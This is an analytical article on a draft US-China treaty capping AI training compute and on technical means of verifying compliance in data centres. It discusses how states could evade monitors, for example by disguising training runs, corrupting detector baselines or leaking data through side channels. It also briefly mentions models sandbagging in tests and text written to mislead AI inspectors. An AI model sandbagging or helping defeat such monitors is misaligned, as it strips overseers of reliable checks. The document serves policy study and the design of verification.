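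The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add members later and would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep records, coordinate inspections and update the technical rules. Its director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Because the council decides by consensus, neither government can outvote the other, but each can also block action against itself. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's approval, so China and the United States could each block one on their own territory. Either could also block a formal finding that it had violated the treaty. Baruch tried to rule out this kind of veto in 1946. The draft allows it and relies instead on the two countries' intelligence services, which would receive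 everything the technical body learns, and on each government's fear of how the other would react to a refusal.

### The thresholds

The draft measures training runs in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a number, such as an addition or a multiplication.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| New training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
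| New training run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Further training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Registration and a monitored site |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also make exceptions, even above the cap, for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

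Countries would have 120 days to find all their large groups of chips, register them and place them in monitored facilities. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, and their serial numbers where possible. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified that it was destroyed. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely.

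The limit of 16 chips is very low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access applies only to quantities of about 760 comparable chips or more. Unlike American export controls, the draft restricts the leading countries themselves, whose chip factories would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips.

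Everyone could keep using the models that existed before the agreement, including those above the cap. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The draft does limit further training, because substantial changes to a model still take many chips.

### What the cap means in chips

The size of a training run in FLOP is

number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × time in seconds

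Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and the developer uses 40 percent of this capacity. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A developer would reach the cap in about 29 days with 1,000 chips, or in about three days with 10,000.

Someone with 16 chips, the most that can stay outside monitored sites, would need about five years to complete a banned run. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that the developer uses half of the chips' capacity and trains with less precise numbers, which doubles each chip's speed. On their assumptions, 16 chips would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week. A developer could therefore easily use unregistered chips for a run that it should have reported, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

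A low cap is harder to police than a high one. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000. A run at the lower figure would cost only about a million dollars. MIRI still chose that figure for its cap because it gave more weight to the danger of setting the cap too high.

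### Why the draft counts operations

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and testing them afterwards might be too late. A developer can estimate a training run's compute, measured in FLOP, before the run begins, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. Larger runs also tend to produce more capable models. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first compute threshold in force came from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked.

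Compute is a rough measure of how capable or risky a model is. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, stresses that other factors also affect what a model can do, and that its abilities alone do not determine its risk. A small model trained on better data can outperform a larger one. A small, specialised model can also be dangerous, as the search for toxic molecules at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed.

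Models can also improve after their main training run. Developers can train them further on particular skills, find better ways to prompt them or let them compute for longer before answering. The draft caps further training, but it sets no FLOP limit on inference. A developer could also use a large existing model to write the training data for a small new one. Inspectors would see that data only if the new run exceeded 10²² FLOP.

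Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges that in setting the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, it is gambling that this is too little to train one with the algorithms and data available when the agreement takes effect.

### Why it also restricts research

Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed cap ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which nobody has to report, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. A single idea can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold.

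The draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many scattered sites, because these would make violations easier to hide. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

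Research is much harder to observe than a data centre, which needs a building, a large power supply and thousands of chips. A few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach to AI. The draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. It would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many millions have some technical knowledge of AI. The approved list of techniques would help, since a developer using a secret method in a medium-sized run would have to show the code to inspectors.

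Even an inspector who could see all the research would often have trouble classifying it, because a more efficient way to train a medical model might work equally well for a general one. Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the plan. The same difficulty arises with stocks of germs under the Biological Weapons Convention.

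American law could be another obstacle. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such restrictions violate free speech.

### Violations and withdrawal

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

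The most controversial article would let a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, even in a country that never joined. The member would have to try other means first unless time was short, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the attack to take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

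In reply to critics of this article, Scher and colleagues say that states already attack programmes they consider intolerable, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think written conditions would deter cheating and make abuse less likely. Abecassis, one of the four authors, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals who face a common threat.

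The Iranian precedent does not help much with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both have nuclear weapons and Iran had none. Neither could count on a promise of no retaliation if it bombed the other's data centres. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text, the drafters said they were not well versed in international law.

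A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms are meant to stop a country from building up its chip industry inside the agreement and then leaving to race to build superintelligence. But a government that had decided to race would probably refuse to give up its chips, and the terms could also discourage countries from joining. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips.

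### The cost of delay and the power of the enforcers

A long halt would delay the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Even if this is too optimistic, a halt of several decades could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has such harms but consider extinction worse because nobody could reverse it. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

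Some critics argue that a halt would slow safety research, because more capable models could help with it. Scher and colleagues answer that such models might be untrustworthy or not good enough to solve the safety problem, and that relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. The two sides disagree largely about whether AI will become useful for the hardest safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Nobody has settled this, and a halt would prevent developers from finding out by building stronger models.

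The agreement would also give governments new powers over computing and research, which Scher and colleagues admit an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that governments can regulate AI chips without mass surveillance. This is plausible for the chip rules, since very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, but less reassuring for the research rules, under which foreign officials could question scientists about their work.

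Most countries would also have little say. They would have to accept the limits and inspections, but only members of the Executive Council could amend the agreement. Other countries could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years.

### The models already in use

Leading models already exceeded the cap when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that about 30 models were above that level as of 2025. The drafters defend the low cap partly by citing the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent, since it also made navies scrap existing ships. They also expected the agreement to take effect only after a year or two, when better algorithms would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable.

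The exemption for existing models is a bigger problem. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that these models could do little to help create superintelligence, so controlling training was enough. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, an agreement would have to control inference too, with more invasive checks. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

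The draft would leave existing models running. They could help a small team do forbidden research, which would make tracking a few thousand human experts less useful. An agreement signed now would therefore need rules on how people may use these models. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden inference, which is harder than detecting a large training run.

### Milder limits

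The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts, published a less restrictive proposal called Plan A in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also calls for a verified agreement between the United States and China, but it would let companies continue towards superintelligence over about a decade instead of a single year. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, argues that a well-managed slowdown would be much better than harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research. If chips kept accumulating under a cap, AI could advance faster and more dangerously once the cap ended.

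The MIRI draft partly addresses this objection, because it allows exceptions for safety testing and lets the council limit yearly chip production. Plan A would give inspectors a harder job, because they would have to recognise safety research in order to favour it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on Plan A, favours open research so that people can identify dangerous work and stop it. Openness would make secret projects stand out more, but it would also spread useful discoveries to countries outside the agreement.

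Other proposals would apply within one country. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that developers submit their most advanced models for testing and that the government be able to block the release of unsafe ones. Like rules of use, this approach would do less about accidents during training, or about a model that a company uses only internally to build its next one.

In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further. He proposes that the government be able to block risky training, and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. For example, if a new generation took six months to build and the wait added three, progress would slow by a third, or by less if developers could do other work on the next model in the meantime. Amodei opposes a general pause, but Lotz (2026) reports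 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

Supporters of pacing AI want progress to remain fast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory of a July 2026 letter on pacing who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the current one. MIRI's draft treaty would instead stop general AI from advancing at all.

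Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A short pause that applied equally to every company could help the leader stay ahead. It is harder to suspect the MIRI draft of protecting the leader, because it would stop all the leading companies from training larger models.

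Milder rules are easier for a government to adopt but can be harder for a rival to check. Chinese officials can see when an American company releases a model, but not when its engineers begin using it to build the next one. MIRI's path to a full agreement begins with steps that would give each side more information. The two governments would first track their own chips and promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later, before accepting any binding cap, they would notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods together.

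## Checking what a declared data centre computes

A cap on AI training means little unless each side can check how the other uses its declared data centres, those it has reported under the agreement. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the owner's chips did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether the owner has other chips that it never reported. Inspectors can investigate the first three inside a declared data centre.

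In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a data centre computes during training. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of its code, data and intermediate results. Inspectors could then check that the record accounted for the saved weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each using some of the data. Anyone with the code, the data and the weights from before a step can repeat that step and compare the result. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat only randomly chosen segments. Jia and colleagues had published the underlying technique, proof-of-learning, in 2021, and Shavit applied it to agreements between states.

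### One inspection from start to finish

Later designs also repeat samples of the work, but they record it with separate devices because inspectors may not be able to trust the chips' own records. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes one such design. Cankaya assumes that the government that owns the data centre is colluding with all its companies to cheat, and that the inspecting government is trying to steal the models.

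Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and its owner declares that they only run one permitted model for customers and are not used for training. The declaration does not prove this, but it commits the owner to a specific claim. If inspectors then find a training run, the owner cannot say that it never ruled out training.

Inspectors then count the chips, check the serial numbers of a random sample, and look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They seal the servers and cables, and use cameras and guards to track who enters and which machines they touch. These checks establish how much computing the building can do and whether anyone has moved or rewired the equipment, provided the seals and cameras work. Cankaya doubts that seals alone would stop a highly capable state, so people or sensors must also watch the site. The owner has to trust that the inspectors will not plant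 a device or steal secrets, but its own staff can accompany them, as hosts did during nuclear inspections.

The inspectors may also want to check that the machines don't already hold a forbidden model. They can fill all the memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it. If a machine returns the right pieces fast enough, its memory has no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours.

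When the chips start work, network taps copy the traffic on every cable between the servers and the outside world. A tap converts each batch of traffic into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and sends only the hashes out of the building. The owner keeps the data, along with a list of what each batch supposedly contains, such as a customer's question and the model's answer. Inspectors cannot read the data from a hash, but they can use it to detect whether the owner has later replaced the data. The owner also receives a copy of everything the tap sends out and can recompute the hashes to check whether the tap is leaking anything else.

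The hashes fix a record of what crossed the cables, but not of everything the chips did. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) present a design for such a tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They note that taps at the edge of a data centre do not directly prevent hidden work, but make it hard to get the results out. Inspectors therefore have to trust that data cannot leave in other ways, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders could realistically hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second, though not to zero. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take less than half a minute.

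The inspectors can choose some of the hashes at random at any later time. The owner must then feed the matching data into a separate group of computers that are inside its own building but have no connection to outside networks. If the data are missing or produce a different hash, the owner fails the inspection. Otherwise these computers repeat the declared work, for example by giving the same question to the same model, and compare the answers.

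Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The owner has to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip was handling at once. Cankaya has used this information to repeat a small language model's computation exactly. A match proves that the declared model and question lead to the recorded answer. A tampered computer might fake a match by copying the expected answer, so a simpler device that the inspectors trust gives the computer only the question and compares the answers itself. The computers then check whether the model is on the permitted list and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose.

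At least three sets of computers do all of this in parallel, including one trusted by the owner, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. A result leaves the building only if all the sets agree on it. The result can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed, or of those that point to suspicious data. The inspecting state would learn that a certain record broke a rule without seeing what was in it. The owner relies on the set it trusts to detect any attempt by another machine to send out more than the agreed result, and the inspecting state relies on its trusted set to detect a false pass.

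### How many samples inspectors need

If a share *p* of the recorded segments is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Segments checked | If 5% are false | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 300 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

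Reaching 95 percent confidence takes about three divided by *p* checks. This number does not depend on the size of the data centre, which makes the method practical. If *p* is 1 percent, 300 checks work as well for a million segments as for ten thousand.

The calculation assumes that the record covers all the work, that the owner finalised it before learning which segments would be checked, and that the inspectors choose segments at random. It also assumes that a check always exposes a false segment. If a check does so only half the time, finding a 1 percent violation with 95 percent probability takes about 600 checks instead of 300. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake a record that passes when inspectors repeat only part of the work, and they list better tests for such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

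Honest segments can also fail, because a stray chip fault can change a result or the software that compares results can misjudge an unusual case. If one honest segment in a thousand fails this way, an inspection with 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but ignoring alarms would let cheats blame violations on faults. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to measure the normal failure rate beforehand and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations. The design doesn't specify what these would involve, which is partly a political question.

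### Six layers of verification

All of this depends on the taps and the re-running computers working as intended. Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Any one layer could in principle be enough to answer all four of their questions.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the code and data they used | Limited versions on sale, but probably hackable |
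| Network taps | Traffic does not fit the declared work | In use in other industries; AI pilots under way |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Electricity use does not fit the declared work | Laboratory tests on AI chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports it | Established elsewhere and could start quickly |
| Interviews with staff | Employees' accounts contradict one another | Established elsewhere and could start quickly |
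| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | In use, but of uncertain effectiveness |

Chips' own security features could give the most complete view, because a chip has direct access to the code it runs and the data it processes. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could then log every job. Confidential computing lets several parties put encrypted data into a program they have all approved, without seeing one another's data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Chips can also prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

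These features protect customers against ordinary hackers, but a treaty would have to rely on them against the state that controls the building, and perhaps the chip's designer. Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new software, but flaws in the hardware itself usually require a new chip. At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

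Taps and sensors avoid this problem because technicians can add them to existing chips and replace them if they prove insecure. Inspectors would use the sensors to measure the chips' power use, estimate from it how much computing the chips did, and compare that with the amount the declared jobs should need. A large surplus would indicate hidden work. But these estimates always have a margin of error, and the most precise version of this check might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip.

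The remaining layers depend on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Under an agreement, inspectors could meet such employees regularly and in person, show them some of their employer's declarations and reward those who report a violation. Inspectors would keep their questions within an agreed scope so that honest employees don't reveal trade secrets. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues expected this layer to weaken as AI took over engineering work, and AI is now taking over that work. People will still have to build and maintain the data centres, but they may not know what the chips are computing.

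Having several layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss one violation in three and their failures are independent, both will miss only one violation in nine. If the same flaw defeats both, the second layer adds nothing. Combining technical and human methods is therefore especially valuable, since anyone involved in tampering with chips or sensors might reveal it.

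Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely" independent, but data from network taps and power sensors may both go to the same secure computers for analysis, so a flaw in those computers could undermine both checks. Adding layers also does not help where all of them are weak. A cheat will look for the weakest point, and excellent checks on declared training are of little use if nobody can tell whether the same chips did something else at night.

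### Equipment that neither side can fully trust

Whoever makes a monitoring device could hide something in it. The inspecting state fears that the owner's chips will give false readings, while the owner fears that the inspectors' devices will copy its models or sabotage its servers. The same trade-off between transparency and security prevented many earlier arms control agreements, but here it depends on what is inside microchips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can build a hidden flaw into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors. The circuit's layout stays the same, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change.

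The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues proposes equipping each data centre with verification hardware. This hardware would be built for a few narrow tasks, making it easier to examine than a general-purpose computer. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), it includes "digital perimeters", which commit the owner to a fixed record of the traffic entering and leaving a group of machines. The Oxford report also proposes running confidential tests in a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that could stand on neutral ground. The owner would submit sensitive data there, and the inspecting state would receive only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a model exceeded the training cap.

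The Oxford scheme confines the hardest problem of trust to one place that both governments can examine and guard, so they would not have to trust the millions of chips that do the everyday work. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so the verification hardware would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

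Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, which they call a trusted cluster. The inspecting state would supply and operate the computers, while the owner of the data would control the room and everything that left it. Each side could then guard against the danger it feared most without relying on the other's assurances. Baker and colleagues also suggest simple, published designs for the monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. Both sides would watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample.

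Cankaya is more pessimistic about reaching agreement on complex chips. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and never succeeded with anything beyond very simple circuits. Cankaya's design therefore works without either side having to trust the other's processors. Both sides must accept only enclosures and optical components that can't compute, such as glass splitters, which send the same light down two fibres and which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

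Experience with nuclear verification gives this approach some support. American laboratories built systems called TRIS and CIVET that measured radiation from a warhead and gave inspectors only a simple result, without revealing the design. But checking whether a measurement matches a stored pattern is far simpler than re-running a language model. Each side's computers would still need complex software, and Cankaya's design is safe only if the different sets of computers do not share a weakness.

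The two designs also expose secrets in different ways. A neutral data centre would require owners to send out models and customer data, at least in encrypted form, and a breach there could affect several countries at once. Cankaya's design would keep the data in the owner's building, but every large site would then need its own secure computers, perhaps three racks, and each set could also leak secrets. A few shared centres are probably better if secure transfer is easier than guarding many small sites, but no test has yet compared the two designs.

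### Tests, costs and timetables

Researchers have made the most measurable progress with power sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a detector only on the current that the chip drew while idle or running a model for users, so anything else would look unusual. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

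Earlier detectors learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden work. The detector in Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy on families of models that were not among its examples. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent in another 2026 study, using measurements from inside the chips instead of an outside sensor. But their detector found only 43 percent of training under one disguise that was missing from its examples. Kimpson's method is promising because inspectors do not have to anticipate every disguise.

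The detector needs an honest recording of permitted work, which inspectors must make on the owner's chips. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, the detector may sound the alarm almost constantly, which they would notice. If the owner corrupts the recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The test was also limited to a single chip and a very small model, and nobody adjusted the disguises in response to the detector.

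One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. A large training run uses many chips at once, so inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many neighbouring chips set them off together. This approach would need testing on a real cluster.

Taps are more developed as commercial products than as tools for verifying treaties. The German stock exchange already uses 60 devices that tap and time-stamp its network traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of an AI data centre would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. Taps on the links between chips would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, because chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. For a $10 billion data centre,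 that is less than $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million between chips. The estimates do not cover guards, inspectors or the computers that re-run samples.

Two companies have started larger trials. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with re-running on a rack of H200s, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after the July 2026 letter on pacing. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and will publish its failures as well as its successes. Both companies stand to gain if this field grows, so independent attacks on their systems are especially useful. A rack is still very small compared with a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

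Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace some of the guarded computers. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights or the question. Such proofs are slow. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that is faster but provides less certainty. The owner commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals a few randomly chosen parts of it.

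Sampling makes even slow proofs more practical, because inspectors need proofs for only some of a company's requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05 percent of the computing of a company with 200,000 chips, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the company's requests had broken the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, if the computing needed per proof keeps growing with model size as it has so far. Current proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the results do not match exactly. Most current proofs also reveal the model's general structure, which a developer may want to keep secret.

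Businesses may develop some of the same tools for their own reasons. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to adapt a model. The company records hashes at intervals, and the customer chooses parts of the work for a protected section of a chip to repeat. This resembles a treaty inspection, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a rival government might not.

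Estimates of how long a full system would take depend on whether they include developing the equipment. Harack and colleagues allow five years of serious effort for both development and installation. Cankaya wants equipment that states could install within weeks or months, using components already on the market. These views are compatible if the years of research come before states decide to install anything. Some links inside data centres use copper cables, which are harder to tap than optical fibre, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturers could start making taps for them.

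Donors gave only $4.1 million in 2024 for research on devices that could enforce rules on AI chips, about the price of 140 H100s. Longview Philanthropy announced a further $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Baker and colleagues expected that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress, and a few small pilots do not yet change that judgement. A treaty signed in 2026 would therefore have to rely mostly on staff, inspectors and intelligence agencies at first.

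### Inference, dangerous models and small training runs

Inference is in some ways easier to record than training. A group of a few hundred chips can run a model by itself, so taps around each group capture what goes in and out. A large training run may involve a whole data centre, so inspectors would have to put taps around all of it or on the very fast links inside. In the discussion under the working paper's online version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

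Inference is harder to check than training. Each segment of a training run starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a false segment has to be consistent with those before and after it. Requests to a finished model are largely separate, and a company with 200,000 chips might handle 17 billion of them a day. A permitted model does the same kind of calculation whether it is helping a student or planning a cyberattack. Re-running a request proves which model answered it, but a person or a program has to read the text to find out what it was for. This puts users' privacy at risk, as well as the owner's secrets. A forbidden answer can also be very short, so leaks far too slow to carry a model's weights could be fast enough to carry the answer.

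Cankaya suggests that AI systems could read the material inside the secure computers and report only a verdict. Unlike human inspectors, they could have their memories erased afterwards. But they can make mistakes, and the material may contain text written to mislead them. Both governments would also have to agree on which AI system to trust.

An inspection can prove that a developer used the declared code and data and stayed below a cap, but not that the resulting model is safe. For that, inspectors need tests of what the model can do, and Baker and colleagues consider the existing tests limited. A model may also perform worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Secure computers would let inspectors run such tests without seeing the weights, but would not make the tests better. The weakness of these tests adds to the case for counting operations, as MIRI's draft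 treaty does.

Small training runs can fall within the margin of error and go undetected. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the cap in MIRI's draft. In a data centre with 100,000 such chips, a run at the cap would use only 0.3 percent of the computing available in three months.

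If power sensors could account for the centre's work only to within 5 percent, the unexplained part could hold about 15 runs at the cap. Re-running samples of the work would be more precise. If the owner disguised one run at the cap as permitted work, inspectors would need about 930 perfect checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding part of it. For a run of 10²² operations, the size at which the draft requires a report, they would need about 93,000. A good inspection system may therefore be able to enforce MIRI's cap, but enforcing its reporting threshold in a large data centre would be very expensive.

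## Finding undeclared computing in time

Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about, so an agreement also needs a way to find the ones nobody has declared, and to find them early. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a verification system must detect forbidden work in time for other states to stop it before it significantly alters the balance of power. Put as a sum, the test is

time to discovery + time to respond < breakout time

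If a secret project needs six months to gain a decisive advantage, and rival governments need two months to agree on a response and carry it out, they have to discover the project within four months.

Emery-Xu and colleagues ask five questions about any proposed limit. How long would it take to discover a violation? How long would the violator need to break out? Could other states disrupt the project in that time? Where would each major power stand if the agreement collapsed? How could states get from the present situation to the proposed one? A flat cap on computing shortens the time to discovery because inspectors don't have to argue about what each computation is for.

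### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors can answer the first two questions with numbers. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

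| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

The shorter this time is, the more often inspectors need to check the material. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs, so they leave out delays that a real project would probably face.

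Iraq showed that good deadlines for declared material were not enough. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. They learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. In 1993 the IAEA began working on ways to check that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. This work led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

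States can decline to sign the protocol. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 31 states had ordinary safeguards but no protocol in force that year. For these, the IAEA could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use. The extra visits the protocol allows are also fairly rare. The website Hiroshima for Peace reports 140 of them in the year to June 2022, compared with 2,262 ordinary inspections.

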